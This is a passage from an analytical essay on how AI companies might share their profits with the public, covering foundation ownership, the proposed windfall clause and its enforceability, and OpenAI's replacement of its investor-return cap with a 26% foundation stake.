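In May 2026, before the listing, Fried and Reiter suggested that Anthropic might have avoided a similar crisis because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss its guardians, a power they call a "kill switch". This power limits the damage guardians can do to investors, but makes it harder for guardians to protect anyone else. A trustee who expects investors to abolish the trust over a $100 billion gift may settle for one of $5 billion.

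They predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians without such a switch. They also warn regulators against relying on guardians at one or two companies, since rivals without guardians would rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up.

They admit that only three companies have had guardians of this kind and that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades. Both failures also have other explanations. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever could undo it, so the trouble may have come from dividing power badly rather than from giving guardians too much of it. Directors with full control would still have hurt investors, but they could have ended the sales. The OpenAI case is even weaker evidence, because witnesses disagree about whether its directors dismissed Altman to defend the mission.

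The dispute's cost to Unilever is also hard to estimate, because its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which many investors disliked. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to want a second account of the events, though it does not make the argument wrong.

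Anthropic's record provides little evidence on whether a kill switch helps. Its trustees and investors have had no public fight, but they may have agreed. After the listing, outside investors could no longer dismiss the trustees on their own, yet they paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had first proposed. They may have trusted the founders to restrain the trust, or doubted that the trust would do anything expensive.

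Guardians who give away money also seem less likely to defeat their own purpose than those who restrict a product. Once $100 billion has reached poor households, a parent company cannot reverse the gift the way Unilever reversed the boycott. The gift could still backfire if a less generous rival pulled ahead in a close race.

### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation can avoid the conflict between profit and giving by owning part or all of a company and spending the dividends on a charitable purpose. The company's directors serve that purpose by making money, so they do not have to choose between the charity and the other shareholders.

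If a foundation owned 28% of the imagined company, and the company paid out half of its $1 trillion annual profit as dividends, the foundation would receive $140 billion a year. That is more than the $100 billion the board would give away by donating a tenth of the profit. The other shareholders would receive the same amount as if a pension fund owned those shares. Premise 3, that sharing the gains lowers the company's value to its shareholders, would not apply, because the foundation is one of the shareholders.

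Several large companies work roughly like this.

- **Novo Nordisk.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of this Danish drug company and controls about 77% of the votes. It pays for scientific research and health projects.
- **Hershey.** A trust controls most of the votes in the American chocolate company, and its income supports a school for children from poor families.
- **Bosch.** A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the German engineering company, but a separate partnership casts nearly all the votes.

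Fried and Reiter distinguish these companies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A body with a mission controls Bosch, but Bosch has no outside investors who could object. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their controlling bodies have missions that fit closely with what those investors want.

The comparison is imperfect. In 2002 the Hershey trustees tried to sell the company so that the school's money would not depend on a single business. They gave up the plan after employees, local people and Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed it. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted much as a demanding investor would, using its votes to replace much of the company's board after the company lost ground to competitors in weight-loss drugs.

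In Denmark, where foundation-owned companies are common, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed companies owned by foundations performed no worse financially than other listed companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies.

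These studies are good evidence that a company can compete for decades with a charity in control, but weaker evidence that the charity caused its success. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already strong, and a strong company would probably have lasted anyway. A badly run company can also survive for a long time because nobody is able to take it over. None of the companies studied had a profit close to 1% of world output.

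Foundation ownership also leaves some problems unsolved. Who benefits depends on the foundation's purpose, and a foundation set up to fund a school in Pennsylvania does not help farmers in Malawi. A foundation that relies on dividends has a reason to want high prices, so the company's customers may end up funding its donations. A fast-growing AI company may also pay no dividends for years, as Mowshowitz expects of Anthropic, and the foundation would then have to sell shares to raise money.

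The founders also have to give the shares away early, before they have sold most of the company to investors. Giving a foundation 28% of the imagined company once it was worth $20 trillion would take $5.6 trillion from its existing owners. An ordinary Delaware board that proposed this would face the same legal objections as it would for any other enormous gift. OpenAI's nonprofit parent already owns a stake in its company, and Anthropic has put shares equal to about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund.

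## A binding promise to give away extreme profits

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company promises to give away a set part of any profit above an extreme threshold. Until its profits pass that threshold, the company pays almost nothing. Like a gift of shares to a foundation, the clause works best if the company agrees to it early. Bostrom mentioned the idea in *Superintelligence*, and O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in a long 2020 report. They thought it deserved more study but were not very confident that companies should adopt it.

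### Why companies would sign early

A company gives up little by promising part of a windfall while it is one of several with a small chance of getting one. Once it has a clear lead, the same promise would cost it a fortune, so it would probably refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect negotiations to go better before some parties are much richer and others resent them. A company that already had the windfall could spend heavily on lobbying against a tax.

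Early signing creates a selection problem, though. Directors who serve shareholders will sign more readily if they think a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point to reassure companies that signing need not look like a boast about their prospects. It is less reassuring for the public, because the company that earns the windfall may be one that correctly judged that its chances were good and refused to sign.

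### The threshold and the brackets

The proposed payments depend on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world's economy. A threshold in dollars would go out of date, since a profit of $1 trillion would be much less remarkable in an economy ten times larger. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
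|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The total payment therefore doesn't jump at a threshold, and the company has no reason to keep its profit just below one. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to reach the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

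The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to let the company and the recipients practice handling small payments before large ones fall due. A company that had made those payments would also find it harder to claim later that it had never meant the promise to be binding.

Suppose a company earns $2 trillion in a year when gross world product is $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below the actual figure.

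- It owes nothing on the first $100 billion.
- It owes 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion.
- It owes 20% of the remaining $1 trillion, which is $200 billion.

The total is $209 billion, about 10% of the profit. If gross world product were $120 trillion, the same company would owe about $171 billion.

The imagined company, with its profit of $1 trillion, would owe about $9 billion, which is less than 1% of its profit and a smaller share than Girard Henderson's company gave to the camp for boys. Even a company that earned 10% of the world's output would give away only about 18% of its profit. Shareholders could keep most of an extreme windfall under these rates, though a company could sign a clause with higher rates.

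*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online response to the proposal, points out a problem with basing the donations on profit before tax. If a government taxes the company at 60% and its profit passes 10% of gross world product, the company could owe up to $1.10 in tax and donations on each further dollar of profit, because American tax law limits deductions for gifts. Counting profit after tax would solve this.

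### Who would receive the money

The company would sign the contract with one or more independent bodies that distribute the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible designs.

- A **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund** would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Several of them might have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country.
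- A **Windfall Trust** would treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. Divided among eight billion people, $209 billion comes to about $26 each.
- An **AI for Good Fund** would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure.

The farmer in Malawi would receive her $26 under the trust, and as a beneficiary she could in principle sue the trustees if they misused the money, a right that public benefit corporation law does not give her. She might do better under the first design, because GiveWell rates several health programmes, such as malaria prevention, as more cost-effective than cash. None of the designs gives her a say over the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left that question out of the proposal, and any shares a company handed over under the clause would carry no votes.

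A government could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but they think that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority, and that a national tax would mostly benefit people in the company's own country. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

Suppose the directors of a young company see a 1% chance that its promise will require it to pay $209 billion in 20 years. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, it would need about $31 billion today to cover that payment. At a 1% chance, the promise costs about $310 million today. If the chance were 50% and the payment three years away, the same promise would cost about $79 billion, roughly 250 times as much.

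In a longer example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion that year and every year afterwards. They suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of this, which they call optimistic, and put the cost of the promise at $649 million. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $447 million in cash that year.

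A commenter on the *FHI Report* asked some accountants about this example and concluded that the promise would probably count as a remote liability, which the company would not even have to disclose. That would change as the windfall became more likely.

### Why a board may sign

The legal defence depends on this low cost. Courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it, so a gift that looks excessive once the company is rich may have been reasonable when the company promised it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. By the end of 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion on them before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth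 far less when Facebook granted them.

The comparison supports the point about timing, but options also give an executive a reason to increase the company's value. A charity waiting for a windfall does nothing to bring it about, so the company needs to gain something else by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill among customers, easier recruitment and better relations with governments.

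The evidence on recruitment includes a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. The reputation may not have caused the whole gap, but a much smaller saving would cover the cost of the clause. At the same 10% discount rate, a company that spends $5 billion a year on pay would recover a cost of $1.1 billion by saving about 2% of that spending every year. AI researchers who own shares might instead ask for more pay, because the promise reduces what those shares could earn.

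Companies have also offered money to avoid political trouble. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much from the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

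A windfall clause may do little to protect a company from taxes, because a private contract cannot stop a government from imposing them. Larks, who criticised the clause's effect on investment, complained that the report presents the clause both as a way to avoid taxes and as no replacement for them. O'Keefe answered that the clause would make such taxes less likely without ruling them out.

The business judgment rule does not require a board to prove that any of these benefits will arrive, so a young company with a remote chance of a windfall could almost certainly sign such a promise. Anthropic's board would have found signing harder to justify in late 2026, because the company's valuation when it listed means its directors would probably have had to assume that the chance of a windfall was much higher than 1%.

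### Why a rich company would still have to pay

By the time a payment falls due, the company already has many of the benefits that justified signing, such as the researchers it hired and the customers it won. Fear of a new tax might still be a reason to pay, perhaps a stronger one than before, but the directors could easily conclude that the goodwill is not worth $209 billion. In that case, the clause works only if the company has to treat the payment as a debt.

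American contract law gives some reason to think such a promise would be enforceable. The recipients can make the agreement an ordinary contract by promising something in return, such as setting up the programmes and publicising the company's gifts. Courts also often enforce a promise to a charity that has relied on it, even if the charity promised nothing.

In Delaware, shareholders would probably have only three years after the clause is signed to challenge it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter their company had signed in 1986. They argued that every payment under the charter was a new wrong. The court held instead that any wrong had happened in 1986, when the company took on the obligation.

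Judges are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an outsider who has done nothing wrong. But in *Revlon*, the court blocked the favourable terms that Forstmann had won, apparently because it did not see Forstmann as an innocent outsider. A court might see a foundation run by the AI company's own executives the same way, so an independent recipient would have a safer claim.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that directors could lawfully sign the clause and then breach their duty by keeping it. No court has ruled on a windfall clause, but they expect courts to reject this argument, since companies could hardly make long-term contracts if a decision that was sound when made became unlawful whenever it turned out badly.

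### Evasion and renegotiation

A company could try to keep the money by making its profits appear smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious ways to do this. If it moves profits to a subsidiary, the clause can count the profits of the whole group. If it pays them out early as dividends, it breaks the law, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. If it sells its AI to a company that never signed, the sale price counts as profit.

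A company could also split into several companies owned by its existing shareholders. Three equal companies with a combined profit of $2 trillion would owe a total of about $17 billion, instead of the $209 billion a single company would owe, because none would reach the third bracket. To prevent this, the clause would have to bind all three companies and apply to their combined profit. A company could also report less profit by overspending on equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some loopholes to remain.

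Even a clause without loopholes binds a company only as long as the recipients enforce it. A company that owed $209 billion could offer $50 billion immediately and threaten years of litigation if the recipients refused. A trustee who wanted to start helping people might accept the offer.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how a promise about very powerful AI can disappear before anyone tests it. From 2019, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The two companies removed that clause in April 2026 and gave Microsoft a licence until 2032, however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Both companies had something to gain commercially from a new deal. A charity would have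 less reason to give up its claim, but also less bargaining power.

A company with a large share of the world's income might also ignore the courts, or bribe and threaten the people who run them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the recipients' legal costs, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

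### Later investors

An investor choosing between two similar companies will prefer the one that has not promised away part of its profits. A signatory could therefore lose the race because it cannot raise enough money. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest that the company could pay the charity in shares instead of cash, and sell later investors a separate class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

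Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst for five years, did not think this would work. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of new shares, and one that owes shares can buy back the same number with cash, so the form of payment makes little difference. Priority matters mainly in bankruptcy, when a company has no windfall to share.

The company could instead exempt all shares that it issues after signing. If a company with 80 shares promised half its profits and then issued 10 more, it would owe at most 44% of its total profit. This would protect new investors, but Larks showed that it would also let founders escape the promise. They could sign while the company was tiny, sell exempt shares until the original shares made up about 1% of the company, and then buy the original shares back.

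O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to create a special class of shares on the day of signing and hold it in trust. The shares would rank behind all others, so they would be worth very little at first. Later investors would know about them and pay less for their own shares. This would make the promise harder to dilute, but a signatory would still raise less money than an identical rival that had promised nothing.

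### Joint adoption

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined. A company could then sign without worrying that it would be the only one bound, and so at a disadvantage to its rivals.

A commenter on the *FHI Report* suggested a similar deal in which companies would insure each other's shareholders against losing the race. O'Keefe thought it might raise antitrust problems, because the law restricts agreements between competitors that weaken competition. Paying the losers' shareholders looks especially risky. Payments to charity look safer, and American regulators have accepted that competitors can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. But Bova and colleagues want the clause to make winning less valuable, and an antitrust authority might object to that aim.

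### Whether the clause would slow the race

Bova and colleagues use a model in which each company chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. Each company considers losing to a rival *e* times as bad as a disaster, so an *e* of 0.5 means half as bad.

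When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's best level of care is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, it chooses a level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Suppose the winner must give away a share *t* of its prize, and the companies dislike this donation by an amount *d* on the same scale. The clause multiplies *e* by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.2, *e* falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's care rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The leader values the prize only 90% as much, but is far more likely to survive to enjoy it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65.

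In the main two-company example, both companies would gain by promising the entire windfall if *d* is no higher than about 0.4. The benefit is larger when there are more rivals or the race is closer. A company whose lead is already large enough for it to take full care gains no safety from the clause and only loses money. That company is the most likely to earn a windfall, and it would have reason to want the clause cancelled.

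These results also depend on each company valuing the donations the same whoever wins. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that they would not if the winning company's chief executive chose the recipients. If a company must give away half its profits, a founder who owns 10% of it sees his own claim fall from 10% of the profits to 5%, but he might gain control over the half given away. A very rich founder with strong political views could easily prefer that, and a rival with opposite views would have even more reason to win first.

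In the model, if the winner values the donations as much as its own profits, and the losers dislike the donations as much as they would dislike the winner keeping the money, the clause changes nothing and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. A founder who gained control of money that would otherwise have gone to other shareholders might race even harder with the clause than without it.

The post's remedy is to name the recipients in advance, for example by promising everyone in the world an equal amount of cash. One reader replied that the designs by O'Keefe and colleagues already put the money outside the company's control. The post's author answered that executives would probably have a lot of influence over how any real trust was set up. That objection is serious for a vague promise to benefit humanity, but much weaker for a contract that names an independent trust and fixes each person's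 share.

### No signatories

In 2020 O'Keefe and his colleagues planned to discuss the clause with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of AI companies and other organisations. By 2023 O'Keefe and Jade Leung were working at OpenAI and Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. As of late 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns came closest to one.

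This is some evidence that firms will keep the gains because they want to. The promise would have cost companies little in 2020, the legal case for it was good, and some of its designers went on to work at leading companies. But the companies may have ignored the clause because a windfall seemed too remote to discuss, or because they preferred to share in other ways.

More recent proposals mostly involve shares. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to the public, as Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a separate entity within the company, but Anthropic had not yet explained who would choose the beneficiaries, so the objection about control of the money applies to that fund too.

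Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that such voluntary schemes will do much to change who holds power. They point to medicine, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually have not received the resulting products, despite several international agreements.

One clear advantage of shares over the illustrative windfall clause is that they can pay out long before profits become extreme. If the imagined company paid out its whole yearly profit of $1 trillion, a 5% stake would earn $50 billion, compared with $9 billion under the clause. With gross world product at $100 trillion, the clause would pay more than the stake only if yearly profit rose above about $1.3 trillion.

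## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its removal

In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and owed everything above the cap to a nonprofit. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares. The nonprofit probably gains from this exchange if OpenAI is merely very successful, but if OpenAI earns profits on the scale the cap was meant for, the nonprofit loses most of what it would have received.

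### The terms of 2019

To raise the billions of dollars it expected to need, OpenAI set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI's nonprofit owned any returns above the limits.

The cap of 100 times worried some people because, as TechCrunch explained, an investment of $10 million would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. On that forecast, the nonprofit would receive nearly all of the value even with a cap that high.

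The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. But OpenAI could still change the terms: it wrote that it was committed to the mission but "may update our implementation as the world changes".

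### Caps that varied by investor and may have been due to rise

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Microsoft invested in July 2019 and was not part of the round capped at 100 times, according to Fortune (2019). In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was "single digits now". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, takes this to mean the cap for new investments. The post suggests it is more accurate to say that OpenAI tended to negotiate caps than to call it a capped-profit company.

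The post also cites 2023 articles in The Information and The Economist reporting that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the post appeared. If the reports were right and the increases compounded, a cap of 10 times the original investment would become about 62 times after ten years and 383 times after twenty. An investment still below the cap would never reach it if it grew by less than 20% a year. OpenAI may therefore have weakened its promise considerably before it removed the cap.

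### What investors wanted

Quartz's *Water is wet. Grass is green* says the capped structure put investors off and that top researchers were leaving for companies that could offer ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had threatened to cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also said it needed the change to raise capital and keep its staff.

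Microsoft also had to agree to new terms. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, along with any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the nonprofit did.

### From the first plan to the recapitalisation

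In December 2024 OpenAI set out a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the idea that October, when news of it came out. She had authority over the plan because OpenAI's parent was a Delaware nonprofit, and the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

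In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still removed the cap when it completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, which replaced the existing claims on the company with new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, and all shareholders now own the same type of stock, with no limit on its value.

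The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the foundation gets extra shares, and the number increases with the price. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" but has not published a formula for the number.

### What Delaware and California required

The two attorneys general agreed not to object in exchange for a list of commitments.

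- **Control.** The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. It must also approve any sale of the company or change to its mission.
- **Safety.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.
- **Services.** The company must give the foundation access to its models, research and staff without charge. If they disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.
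- **Oversight.** The company must publish a report on its progress at least once a year. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights.

The foundation therefore has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of directors. But the rule about considering only the mission covers safety and security. It does not mention prices, dividends or gifts, so those decisions fall under the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also lets the foundation's board give up its controlling shares. The notice period would give the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

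Neither Delaware nor California required a cap on returns or set a minimum that the foundation must spend. Both did consider the price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and California relied on it being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

The founders voluntarily started a nonprofit in 2015, and charity law then limited what anyone could take from it. The nonprofit gave up a valuable claim in return for its 26% stake, and two states were checking that the exchange was fair. The stake is therefore weak evidence that a company will give away shares voluntarily. It is better evidence that an early commitment can partly survive when a public official has the power to defend it.

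### The old claim against the new one

OpenAI's actual caps are not public, so this example is simplified. Suppose investors had put in $60 billion at an average cap of 10 times, leaving aside employees' shares, the warrant and any annual rise in the cap. Under the cap, investors would receive the first $600 billion the company paid out, and the nonprofit would receive everything after that. Under the new terms, the nonprofit receives 26% of every dollar from the start.

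| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $811 billion | $211 billion | $211 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit's claims under the old and new terms are equal at about $811 billion, which is $600 billion divided by 0.74. At $10 trillion, the new terms leave the nonprofit $6.8 trillion worse off. The warrant would reduce this gap, but the nonprofit's share would have to rise to 94% to close it.

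The cap also had a weakness, because every new investment raised the amount investors could claim first. OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). If all of that money had been capped at 10 times the investment, investors would have been entitled to the first $1.85 trillion, and the foundation's old claim to the remainder would be worth more than a 26% share only if the total exceeded $2.5 trillion. New share sales also shrink the foundation's 26% stake unless it buys its part of them. But the shares still earn something in a bad outcome, when the old claim would pay nothing.

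The cap would also have made low prices easier to justify. Once investors had received their maximum, charging customers less would have cost only the nonprofit. Now each dollar of profit that OpenAI forgoes costs shareholders other than the nonprofit 74 cents, however much they have already received.

### When 26% is worth more than everything above a cap

The value of the two claims depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. The foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. Many different forecasts would produce that valuation, and whether the foundation gained or lost from the exchange depends on the forecast.

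Suppose OpenAI has a 1% chance of paying its owners $10 trillion and otherwise pays them $400 billion. The average is close to $500 billion. A 26% share is then worth about $129 billion on average, and the capped claim is worth $94 billion, so the nonprofit got a good deal. Now suppose OpenAI has a 5% chance of paying out $10 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is again $500 billion and the share is worth $130 billion, but the capped claim is worth $470 billion. (Both examples ignore interest.)

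These figures assume that the cap has no effect on how well OpenAI does, which investors would dispute. If the cap had left OpenAI with too little money to pay out more than $800 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion. If ordinary shares let OpenAI pay out $2 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% share would be $520 billion. For the nonprofit to expect more money from the $10 trillion outcome, removing the cap would have to make that outcome more than 3.6 times as likely.

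It is hard to know whether the cap deterred investors that much. Microsoft invested $13 billion while it was in force, and SoftBank threatened to withhold only a third of its money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, within five months of removing the cap, but by then ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and investors might have accepted almost any terms. The cap surely put OpenAI at some disadvantage against companies that offered unlimited returns, but a 3.6-fold effect on the chance of an extreme outcome seems too large to assume without better evidence.

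OpenAI could also have asked investors for a smaller concession. For example, it could have given them ordinary shares until total payouts reached $5 trillion, then sent most of the rest to the nonprofit. Investors who thought payouts that large were very unlikely would have lost little by agreeing, just as a company gives up little by signing a windfall clause early. The warrant is a modest version of this, because it gives the foundation more only in the outcomes where the foundation gave up the most.

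### OpenAI's defence and its critics

When OpenAI announced the deal, its board chair, Bret Taylor, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit stayed in control, had become one of the best-resourced charities ever, and would have more to spend the more OpenAI succeeded. He also said the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". In an earlier post, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), he said the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required.

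The point about timing is the strongest of these. If AI causes serious harm on the way to AGI, a charity that can spend billions before AGI arrives may do more good than one that receives trillions afterwards. The point about growth is a weaker defence of the exchange, because the nonprofit's old claim also grew with OpenAI's success and entitled it to every dollar paid out above the cap.

Critics doubt that the foundation controls the company. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within a week. Quartz calls the $130 billion stake "window dressing" and expects the foundation's control to become largely ceremonial, since OpenAI's survival depends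 on keeping investors happy.

The two boards also overlap. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also to sit on the company's board, and one of those directors was due to leave the company's board within a year. If the company wanted the foundation to give up something valuable, mostly the same people would decide for both sides. California's remedy is annual training in the separate duties they owe to each board. An independent recipient, of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues recommended for the windfall clause, would have had more reason to hold out for better terms.

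### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict. His claims could survive only if any harm to him came after the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jurors took less than two hours to find that any harm came earlier.

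The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, or whether 26% was a fair price for the capped claim. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI has taken a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI to that court.

Musk could sue only because he claimed a personal stake as a donor. The farmer in Malawi is one of the people OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit, but she would have to rely on the attorneys general to act for her.

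### What the foundation has paid out

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was shares, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to shares, presumably the warrant. That year the foundation gave more than 200 organisations a total of about $41 million, roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets.

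That percentage is a little unfair, because the nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025 and received its shares in late October. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the nonprofit's grant recipients, including Dollar For, which helps poorer patients get their medical bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs.

The OpenAI Foundation's plans are much larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI, without saying over how many years. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In May it set aside $250 million for the effects of AI on jobs and the economy. By October neither it nor Anthropic had given detailed plans for their largest funds,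 according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The foundation has also announced a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, which might eventually help someone like the farmer in Malawi.

Even $1 billion a year is only about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one. It has some excuse for spending slowly, because its wealth is almost entirely shares in one unlisted company and a new charity needs time to hire staff. That excuse will no longer hold if spending is still this low several years after OpenAI lists.

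### OpenAI's own listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic. OpenAI said that it had not decided when to list and that some things would be easier to do as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December it was expected to list in the first half of 2027.

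Meanwhile OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI therefore still needs to please investors, even with the cap removed.

A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares and spend the money. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a quarter of the company would be worth about $310 billion. A listing would also make the cap very hard to restore, because public investors would have paid a price based on uncapped returns, and a new cap would reduce the value of their shares.

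## Giving the public shares in AI companies

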